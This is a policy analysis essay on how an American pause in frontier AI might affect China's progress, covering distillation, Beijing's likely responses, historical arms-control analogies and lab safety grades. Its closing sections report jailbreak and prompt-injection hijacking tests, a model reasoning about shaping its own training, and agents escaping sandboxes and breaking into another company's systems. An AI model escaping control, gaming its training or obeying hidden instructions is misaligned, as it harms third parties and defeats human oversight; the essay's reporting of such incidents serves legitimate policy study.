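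A developer of the open model Olmo 3 is more sceptical in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects. The post converts the February figures into 150 to 400 billion tokens (fragments of words) of training data. Olmo 3 used 20 billion for a comparable stage, so this is enough to improve a model noticeably, but the developer doubts that it is crucial. By the same conversion, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, so an estimate based on the February figures may be too low for the summer.

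*The Distillation Game* (2026) suggests why more data might not bring proportional gains. It reports an experiment in which a small open model was trained on the written reasoning of three American models. The small model scored 52 to 55 percent on school-level mathematics problems, compared with 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone. On a harder set, it scored 12 to 16 percent with the written reasoning and 11 percent without it. A model this small may be unable to learn the harder material, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a Chinese flagship. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a copied model acquires all the abilities of the original.

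Reinforcement learning also limits copying. In this stage of training, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Interconnects points out that the attempts must come from the model being trained, so a Chinese company needs its own chips for most of the work. An American model can still write the tasks or grade the attempts, and Anthropic found Zhipu using Claude for both.

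China's Ministry of Commerce denies the accusations. In a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it points to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases and argues that American companies distil Chinese models too. The short interval is a reason to doubt that the newest American model contributed much, but Chinese companies could have been copying older models for months.

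### What else a follower can borrow

Published American research helps AI developers in China. A pause would not withdraw existing papers and might not cover university research, so Chinese developers would lose this help slowly. They would also lose less than they once would have, because American companies now keep many of their best methods secret.

Knowing that something works can be valuable even without knowing how. Suppose the leader funds ten research projects and only one succeeds. A follower that learns which one succeeded can fund that project alone, and may spend less on it because it knows roughly what result to expect. During a pause, the leader would produce no new successes to copy, and a follower that had used up the old ones would have to fund its own failed projects.

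The accusations above are about models' outputs, but a company that stole a model's weights would have the model itself. If China stole the best American weights, it could erase a nine-month lead overnight, whether or not the United States had paused. This would be a one-time gain and wouldn't permanently speed up Chinese progress. Stolen methods would help more gradually, because China would still need chips to use them.

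American companies also give some models away. The three agencies list GPT-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, among the models that Moonshot copied. But Chinese developers release open models too, and an American pause wouldn't stop them from learning from one another.

### Why a follower slows as it catches up

A follower can make quick progress while it has many proven American results to reproduce. This would help explain how Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier on small budgets. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. As a follower catches up, fewer of these results are left to reproduce, and it has to discover more for itself.

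A simple model shows what this would mean during a pause. Call the speed at which Chinese developers would progress with nothing left to borrow their own speed. Assume that the rest of their progress comes from catching up, and that it shrinks in proportion to the lead:

**rival speed = own speed + (1 − own speed) × remaining lead ÷ starting lead**

Rivals move at a speed of 1 when the pause begins and slow to the speed they can manage on their own when the American lead disappears. The table applies this to a full American stop that begins with a nine-month lead. Its figures for the rivals' own speed are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true one.

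| Own speed | Average rival speed over 6 months | Lead after 6 months | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 3.4 months | 10 months |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 3.9 months | 12.5 months |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 4.3 months | 18 months |

Even if Chinese developers could make only a fifth of their normal progress alone, they would average more than three quarters of normal speed over the first six months of a pause, because they would still have plenty of American work to reproduce. So China's dependence on America protects the American lead much less in a short pause than in a long one.

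The assumption of a steady decline could be wrong, because Chinese companies may get most of their benefit from each new American model soon after its release. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If companies get most of the benefit that quickly, their progress would slow earlier in a pause than the table suggests.

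### Chinese discoveries and AI researchers

Kimi K3 shows that at least one Chinese laboratory, Moonshot, can do more than copy. Models use a mechanism called attention to look back over the text they have read, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot's alternative, Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a compact memory and lets different parts of it fade at different rates. Moonshot adapted it from earlier published designs and wrote its own software to run it efficiently. A pause on American frontier models would not have deprived Moonshot of any of this. Some Chinese techniques have in turn become central to American models, according to mtslive.

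A shortage of chips may even have encouraged such work. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, who thinks an extremely talented small team made up for much of Moonshot's deficit in compute. Heim argued in 2025 in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that a country with far fewer chips could still match individual models, since even American companies use only a fraction of their chips to train a flagship model.

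K3 is weaker overall than its best results suggest, though. It topped a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, whose chief executive told The Information that the model challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by distillation. But scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 still trailed an American model seven months older on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. CyberScoop reports that Moonshot itself conceded that K3 trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

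The same analysis finds that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on one popular index since autumn 2025, but aren't on course to catch up on Epoch's broader index. It offers several explanations for the faster progress, including distillation, the advantage of following a leader, and a focus on skills that public tests measure. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, concludes that benchmark data alone can't show how much of Chinese companies' progress is their own and how much came from copying.

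Chinese developers could come to depend less on American progress by using AI to do research. Anthropic found Alibaba using Claude to build training environments and study model architectures. If a pause took American models off sale, Chinese researchers would still have K3, which matches Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. Faster kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Writing kernels is only one part of AI research, but a country that can automate enough parts needs another country's results less.

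### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government accidentally ran something like a small trial of restricted access. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards, according to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026). It covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company responded by disabling both models for everyone, according to Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said access would return the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

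*Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and described it as competitive with Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out 37 days earlier and was suspended for 19 of those days, so Moonshot had at most 18 days of public access to it before releasing K3. Training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch would almost certainly take longer. If the three agencies are right that Moonshot used Fable 5 data, the data probably improved a model that was already largely built.

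The episode is therefore evidence that Chinese companies can release a strong model without uninterrupted access to the newest American one. But we can learn little from it about a longer pause. Anthropic's older models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, so Chinese companies still had good models to copy. The order restricted access but did not forbid American companies to do research. Even if the order had stopped all Chinese progress, the delay would have been 19 days, too short to detect when companies release major models weeks or months apart.

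### Staff, capital and data centres

A pause could also speed China up by driving people and resources out of the United States. Kahn reports that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Nineteen days is too short to test this, since most people take longer to change jobs and countries. A year-long halt would give people a stronger reason to leave, especially those who want to work at the frontier. Those who left would take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them, so even a small number could matter.

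Investors can move faster than researchers, and Marcus also expected the order to make investors doubt that American AI companies were a safe investment. It is less clear whether their money would help China. If Chinese laboratories already have more money than they can spend on scarce chips, as Interconnects suggests, extra investment would add little. Anthropic thinks the laboratories are short of capital as well as chips, in which case it would add more.

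Companies can't easily move a data centre, but they can change who uses it. Chinese companies already rent American chips in Southeast Asia. If American companies gave up some of their capacity there during a pause, Chinese companies might take it over, unless the US government restricted remote access first. This transfer may be the most serious form of relocation, because Chinese developers lack chips more than anything else.

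Some of the staff and money would probably go to countries other than China. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has plenty of capital and large data centre projects, and could invite American developers to continue their work there. That would defeat part of the purpose of the pause, but it wouldn't give China the lead. It could create a third competitor, perhaps one friendly to the United States but outside its rules. If allies paused too, developers would have fewer places to go, and control over chip exports would give the United States some influence over the remaining countries. Pacing would also give people less reason to leave than a halt, since they could still do frontier work at home.

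### Pausing releases or pausing research

A pause on releasing models and a pause on research would affect Chinese developers in different ways.

| Channel | Pause on releases only | Pause on research, with existing models on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | New models stay out of reach; old ones remain | Old models remain; no new ones appear |
| Published research | Continues if companies still publish | Frontier findings dry up |
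| Knowledge of what works | Leaks or announcements can still reveal new successes | No new American successes |
| Theft | Secret models become more valuable to steal | Existing models and methods remain exposed |
| Open weights | No new American releases | Few or no new American releases |

Limiting access seems to reduce copying. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which was open to the general public. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of Fable's safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model.

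mtslive notes that slower public releases need not mean much slower progress inside American companies. Suppose that for six months American developers work at full speed but release nothing, while Chinese developers average 0.85 of their normal speed. A nine-month lead would grow to 9.9 months. If American research stopped instead and China moved at the same speed, the lead would shrink to 3.9 months.

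Anyone worried only about China should therefore prefer a pause on releases. But such a pause would do much less about loss of control, because companies could still build dangerous systems and use them internally to develop stronger ones. Companies would also lose sales that help pay for research. A pause on research would address loss of control more directly, but it would shrink the American lead.

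### A range for rival speed

For a six-month stop to American research, a reasonable estimate of average rival speed is 0.75 to 1, with 0.85 to 0.9 most likely. A nine-month lead would then shrink to between 3 and 4.5 months. For a twelve-month stop, the range widens to 0.6 to 1, because Chinese developers would have less left to borrow but more time to attract staff and make discoveries. The United States would then finish anywhere from almost two months ahead of China, at a speed of 0.6, to three months behind, at a speed of 1.

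These ranges assume that the lead is nine months at the start, existing models stay on sale, and China's access to chips does not change much. They are judgements informed by the model above. If Beijing responded by spending much more, or if AI sped up Chinese research beyond its normal pace, rival speed could rise above one.

The most useful missing figure is the proportion of a Chinese release that comes from the public capabilities of American models, a measure mtslive proposes. Current tests don't provide it. The method in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) compares a suspect model with models the tester trains for the purpose. It identified every copied model in a small trial with no false positives, but repeating it at frontier scale could be expensive. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes another approach, in which a developer hides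 detectable signals in its model's outputs. Both methods can help establish that a company copied a model, but they don't measure how many months the copying saved.

Researchers could measure this by training two versions of the same model, one with the outputs of American models and one without, and converting the difference in ability into months. Chinese companies are best placed to do this but have little reason to publish the answer. Anthropic has already run distillation experiments and found significant gains from fewer exchanges than Chinese companies collected. Publishing the size of those gains would help narrow the range. If copying accounted for 30 percent of a Chinese model's progress, losing it would probably slow its developer by less than 30 percent, because the developer would use its staff and chips to work on a substitute.

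## Whether Beijing would slow down, carry on or speed up

Beijing could respond to an American pause by slowing its own developers, letting them carry on or pushing them harder. The estimates of rival speed so far assume that it would leave its AI policy much as it is. The table applies each response, with illustrative speeds, to a full American stop that begins with a nine-month lead.

| Beijing's response | Chinese speed | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 12 months |
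|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the pause | 0 | 9 months | 9 months |
| Slows part of the way | 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Carries on | 0.85 | 3.9 months | China 1.2 months ahead |
| Speeds up | 1.25 | 1.5 months | China 6 months ahead |

The United States stays ahead after six months whatever Beijing does, though sometimes only just. After twelve months, Beijing's choice decides who leads.

### Reasons to slow down

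Xi Jinping has repeatedly said that people must keep control of AI. He said it at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing promotes as an alternative to American-led arrangements, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He said it again at the White House in September, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). Some Chinese scientists go further. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist, joined Western researchers in Beijing in stating that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

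The think tank also says the Communist Party has a selfish reason for caution, since a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the party's rule. But the think tank suspects the party worries mostly about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, because the party believes it has Chinese laboratories under control. If so, an American pause would remove most of what Beijing fears and much of its reason to slow down in return.

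China's domestic rules show that the government could make its AI companies pause, but it has used this power mainly to control what chatbots tell people. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to assess its security and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. But research that a company doesn't offer to the public is exempt, so a laboratory could train a dangerous model and use it internally to build a stronger one without breaking the rules.

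A country that expects to fall further behind may also want a freeze, but that is a reason to sign a joint one. Once the United States has stopped by itself, China no longer risks falling further behind, and it gains ground every month it keeps going.

In a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called DMMF doubted that China would build AGI if Western companies stopped, partly because powerful AI could challenge the Communist Party and its ideology. A commenter who had spent almost a decade in China replied that China gave up nothing by talking of restraint, because it was nowhere near building anything significant. Chinese companies are much closer now, but China still gives up little by talking of restraint while the United States is ahead. It would give up a lot only when restraint meant passing up the lead.

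### Reasons to carry on

Carrying on would require no decision from Beijing. Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu compete with one another for customers and staff, and if Anthropic stopped, none of them would gain by doing the same. To bring about a pause, the government would have to order them all to stop at once.

China's plans for AI give it little reason to speed up. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but sets no target for superintelligence. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the *Cairo Review*, describes China's leading AI developers as civilian companies that concentrate on civilian uses and have little or no connection to the military. A government that mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals doesn't need to overtake the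 United States, but it does want its companies to keep improving their models.

China's chip purchases also suggest that Beijing is not in a hurry to overtake. If it were, it would want every Nvidia H200 it could get, since that is the most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy under licence. But US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that they had placed few orders for it while China tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Bessent had an interest in playing down the effect of American chip sales, and Beijing could decide to buy more as soon as a pause began.

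### A chance to overtake

Another commenter in DMMF's thread argued that countries are most dangerous when they see a brief chance to win. An American pause could give China such a chance. Chinese leaders would know that the United States still had far more chips and might resume at any time, so they would have to act before the pause ended.

Beijing has mobilised quickly before. Within a year of Washington tightening its chip controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. But China was responding to a threat to its supplies. It might not make the same effort to exploit the opportunity of a pause by democracies, especially if officials doubted that superintelligence was close.

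China's shortage of chips would limit how much it could speed up. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimate implies, Chinese developers would need about 56 percent more research compute to go 25 percent faster. New chip factories take years to build, so in a six-month pause developers would have to get most of that compute by diverting chips from serving customers or by pooling what several companies own. A longer pause would give them more time to buy, smuggle and manufacture chips. Beijing would most likely carry on during a short pause, because it would have to overrule its companies to slow down and lacks most of the chips it would need to speed up.

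FP Analytics warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American AI projects for fear of a lasting American advantage. A pause could reduce that danger even if China sped up, because Beijing would have less reason to act if it could see that American developers had stopped.

### How Beijing reacted to the calls to slow down

Bessent said on 8 September 2026 that "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause." Four days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and that weekend Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, replied that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only hinder AI governance. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), he also wanted all parties to promote open and inclusive development together.

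Other Chinese reactions were harsher. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

These reactions are weaker evidence about a pause than they seem, because most of the critics were attacking Amodei's call, in the same essay, for Washington to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan cites, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, speaking to Castillo and Chan, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States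 sought it while restricting China's access to compute. Nobody has yet tested how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown that came without new restrictions on China.

State television had already suggested two conditions for talks. The two countries would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to prove that its rules bind its own companies before asking China to restrict anything. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, since Washington had held back releases by Anthropic and OpenAI but taken no steps against Chinese open models.

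### The talks of September and November

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but no commitment to slow AI development.

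The Chinese text calls the dialogue the "AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the term does not appear in China's list of results.

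The accounts diverged further after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | The leaders agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement | Not mentioned |
| Guardrails | The leaders agreed that some were necessary | Not mentioned |
| Human control | Discussed in connection with military decisions | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI always remains under it |

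The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only Xi's general call for the two countries to coordinate on safety risks and keep AI under human control. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military agreement would work. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power.

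Even if both leaders did agree on military AI, that would be weak evidence that they could agree on a pause. The Australian Institute of International Affairs article points out that an army has its own reasons to keep humans in charge, because it endangers itself first if its weapons escalate a conflict without permission. It can follow such a rule without trusting its enemy. But a country that pauses frontier AI gives up something it may badly want, and has to worry about whether its rival is pausing too.

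Between the two summits, on 16 October, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology behind models trained on sensitive national data and behind AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country.

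The draft export controls would restrict what leaves China without limiting what Chinese developers can build, so they are no sign that Beijing wants to slow down. They could matter more if a pause put China ahead. American developers would then be trying to copy Chinese methods, and the controls would block some of the ways to do so. They would not block the main route for distillation, because the draft does not cover access to models through programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

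### The nuclear test moratorium

In March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced a one-sided pause in testing and invited the United States and Britain to stop too. Both kept testing. The United States set off 35 explosions in the Pacific that spring and summer, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

President Eisenhower had made a different offer in August. The United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October, when test-ban negotiations were to open in Geneva, if the Soviet Union stopped too. Soviet scientists carried out two more tests in early November. After that, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests for almost three years, although no treaty required them to stop.

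The Soviet Union ended the moratorium while the diplomats were still talking. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume, and the first explosion came on 1 September. The Soviets carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the most powerful explosion in history. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. In March 1962, President Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had brought substantial gains, and argued that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for experiments that might never take place.

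The United States could withstand this setback because it still had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. The setback also did not prevent a later agreement. In June 1963 Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained, and eight weeks later the American, British and Soviet governments signed a treaty banning all but underground tests. The Cuban missile crisis had already frightened both sides, so Kennedy's promise was not the only reason for the treaty.

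The nuclear test moratorium suggests that rivals can both hold back for years without a treaty, but three features made it easier than an AI pause would be. Instruments in other countries could detect a large nuclear explosion, whereas a satellite image of a data centre does not show whether its chips are training a new model or serving customers. Both sides also kept building warheads during the moratorium, so they gave up much less than a full halt to frontier AI would require. Finally, a surprise advance in AI might decide the AI race within a few months, which a surprise round of nuclear tests could not have done for the arms race.

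Kennedy's complaint about his scientists applies well to AI. A laboratory that sent its researchers home for a year would struggle to restart quickly if China broke an informal understanding. Pacing would keep researchers at work, as would a pause that moved them to safety research.

### Nixon and biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. His advisers considered the weapons too unpredictable to be of much military use, and the United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. It also had an interest in discouraging poorer countries from copying a cheap weapon.

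Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but it dropped that demand in 1971 and signed the convention in April 1972. The treaty provided for no inspections, and within about two years the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a huge weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

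Soviet officials may not even have believed that Nixon was showing restraint. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed the announcement and had assumed that the Americans had hidden their programme more carefully. Chinese officials might likewise disbelieve an American AI pause unless they could see for themselves that the laboratories had stopped.

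The Soviet deception did the United States little harm, since the secret weapons never gave Moscow a decisive advantage. A secret AI programme could do much more harm if it produced systems that did give such an advantage. Parts of it would also be harder to hide, because frontier training needs large data centres, while a weapons plant can look like a medicine factory. But even inspectors who could count every chip would struggle to tell what researchers had learned about using them more efficiently.

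How well the case fits depends on how useful and controllable frontier AI turns out to be. If nobody can control it, a country that renounces it gives up something dangerous and of little use, much as Nixon did. But most governments expect AI to bring them wealth and power, so they would find it far harder to give up.

### Stopping first or offering to stop

Supporters of the United States pausing first argue that this would prove it is serious and so make an agreement more likely. The conditions broadcast on Chinese state television give this argument some support, since a law that halted American developers would clearly meet the condition that rules bind America's own companies.

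The United States would want to keep its chip controls during a pause, and probably tighten them, because they are the main thing slowing China down. The controls would make a pause less risky for the United States, but they would also make it look to Beijing like another attempt to contain China. Washington could lift some of them to seem more sincere, but Chinese developers would then move faster while American developers were paused.

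Opponents argue that a country that stops first has nothing left to bargain with. How true this is depends on how easily it can start again. Eisenhower's pause in nuclear testing was for a fixed period and depended on Soviet restraint, so he could end it without new legislation. A president bound by Sanders and Casar's bill would need new legislation to end the pause, but could still offer to ease chip restrictions if China agreed to pace its AI development, as Goldstein and Salib propose.

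The fairest comparison is between stopping first and publicly offering to stop if China does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would agree to a slowdown in 20 cases out of 100 after such an offer, and in 25 if the United States first stopped for six months. Stopping first would produce five more agreements. In the other 75 cases, if China carried on at 85% of its normal speed, the United States would lose about five months of its lead by stopping first, whereas it would lose none if China rejected an offer.

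In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing on its own, but the United States did not stop in response. Eisenhower's later conditional offer brought a joint halt within about eleven weeks. The Soviet move had added to the public pressure on Eisenhower, however, so it may have helped to produce his offer. The biological weapons case is better evidence that a one-sided step can lead to a treaty, but it does not show that the other side will keep it.

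The United States could take some first steps without losing much of its lead. The Center for American Progress suggests that American companies publish their research on alignment and control even if China publishes nothing, because Chinese developers might use it to make their own models safer. It also proposes that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped and attacked another company. Neither step would require American developers to stop, and both could give Beijing a better reason to slow down than it has now. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump could offer a conditional slowdown there before any American laboratory had paused, though he has shown no sign of wanting a slowdown.

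## How much worse an authoritarian lead would be

If Beijing kept developing AI through a long American pause, China could end up ahead. The harm would depend on whether Chinese developers are more likely than American ones to lose control of their systems, whether China's lead would last, and how bad the resulting order would be. Someone can think Chinese laboratories are careless and still expect their lead to fade within a year, or dread a Chinese-led world while believing Chinese engineers are as careful as any.

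### Grades for safety practice

The broadest comparison of companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in 2023. Seven reviewers, one of them based in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows average scores out of 4.3.

| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
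|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US-owned | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

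The five American-owned companies scored about 1.8 on average and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But the American scores ranged from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread almost twice the gap between the two averages, and xAI scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. So which American company leads may matter as much as whether the leader is American.

The existential safety column, which grades companies' plans for keeping control of very powerful systems, is the most relevant to loss of control. The highest grade in it is a D+. If nobody has a working method for controlling a superhuman system, a developer with a D+ may be no better able to do it than one with an F.

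Publishing also raises a company's grade. Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. A laboratory can test without publishing, so a low grade partly reflects secrecy. Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not do the same.

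### Tests of misuse

Most published test results are about misuse, meaning whether a user can get a model to help with something harmful. Chinese models usually do worse than American ones, but they differ a lot from one another.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards 98 to 100 percent of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but failed against Claude. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. However, The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 both resisted a three-year-old trick that worked on DeepSeek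 V4 Pro.

In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found that this earlier Zhipu model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

This evidence is of little use for judging the risk of loss of control, because the American advantage is best documented for safeguards against misuse, which are only loosely related to that risk. A model that helps a criminal is still obeying someone, which a model out of control would not do. A company could build a model with no safeguards against misuse that still did exactly what its makers wanted. Weak safeguards do suggest that a company spends little on safety in general, which is a reason to worry about its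 other precautions.

Hijacking tests come closer. They check whether an AI agent will follow instructions that somebody has hidden in an email or document instead of its user's. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far easier to hijack than the best American ones. In 2026 it tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, using the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each test, and never managed to hijack it. When a program kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones. At least one Chinese developer has therefore closed much of the gap in resistance to hijacking.

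### Signs of lost control

There is less direct evidence about loss of control, and it doesn't show a clear divide between countries. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, monitors models from 15 developers around the world. Its *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reported that in 2025 risk was low and stable for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and had risen and then fallen for DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, while loss-of-control risk had risen sharply for xAI's Grok. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

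In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) report that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. They noticed this while reading records of routine tests at Apollo Research. The habit is worrying because a model with bad aims could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training didn't change those aims, and act on them afterwards. In the examples Højmark and Newman found, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. They guess that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model worked out what its graders would reward. American laboratories train their models in the same general way, so the habit is weak evidence of a specifically Chinese failing.

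AI systems from both countries have also escaped. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In August the research firm Frontier Security reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had escaped from a cybersecurity testing environment built by a British government institute, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. The American incident was more serious because it reached another company's systems. But counting incidents makes whichever country hides them better look safer, and American laboratories, which have more chips, probably run far more agents.

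In its official documents, the Chinese government takes the danger seriously. The Straits Times traces official concern to a 2024 framework, which acknowledged that future AI might copy itself, obtain outside resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and guidelines from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that the newest framework warns that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. State-backed researchers also test for some of these risks. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models for strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

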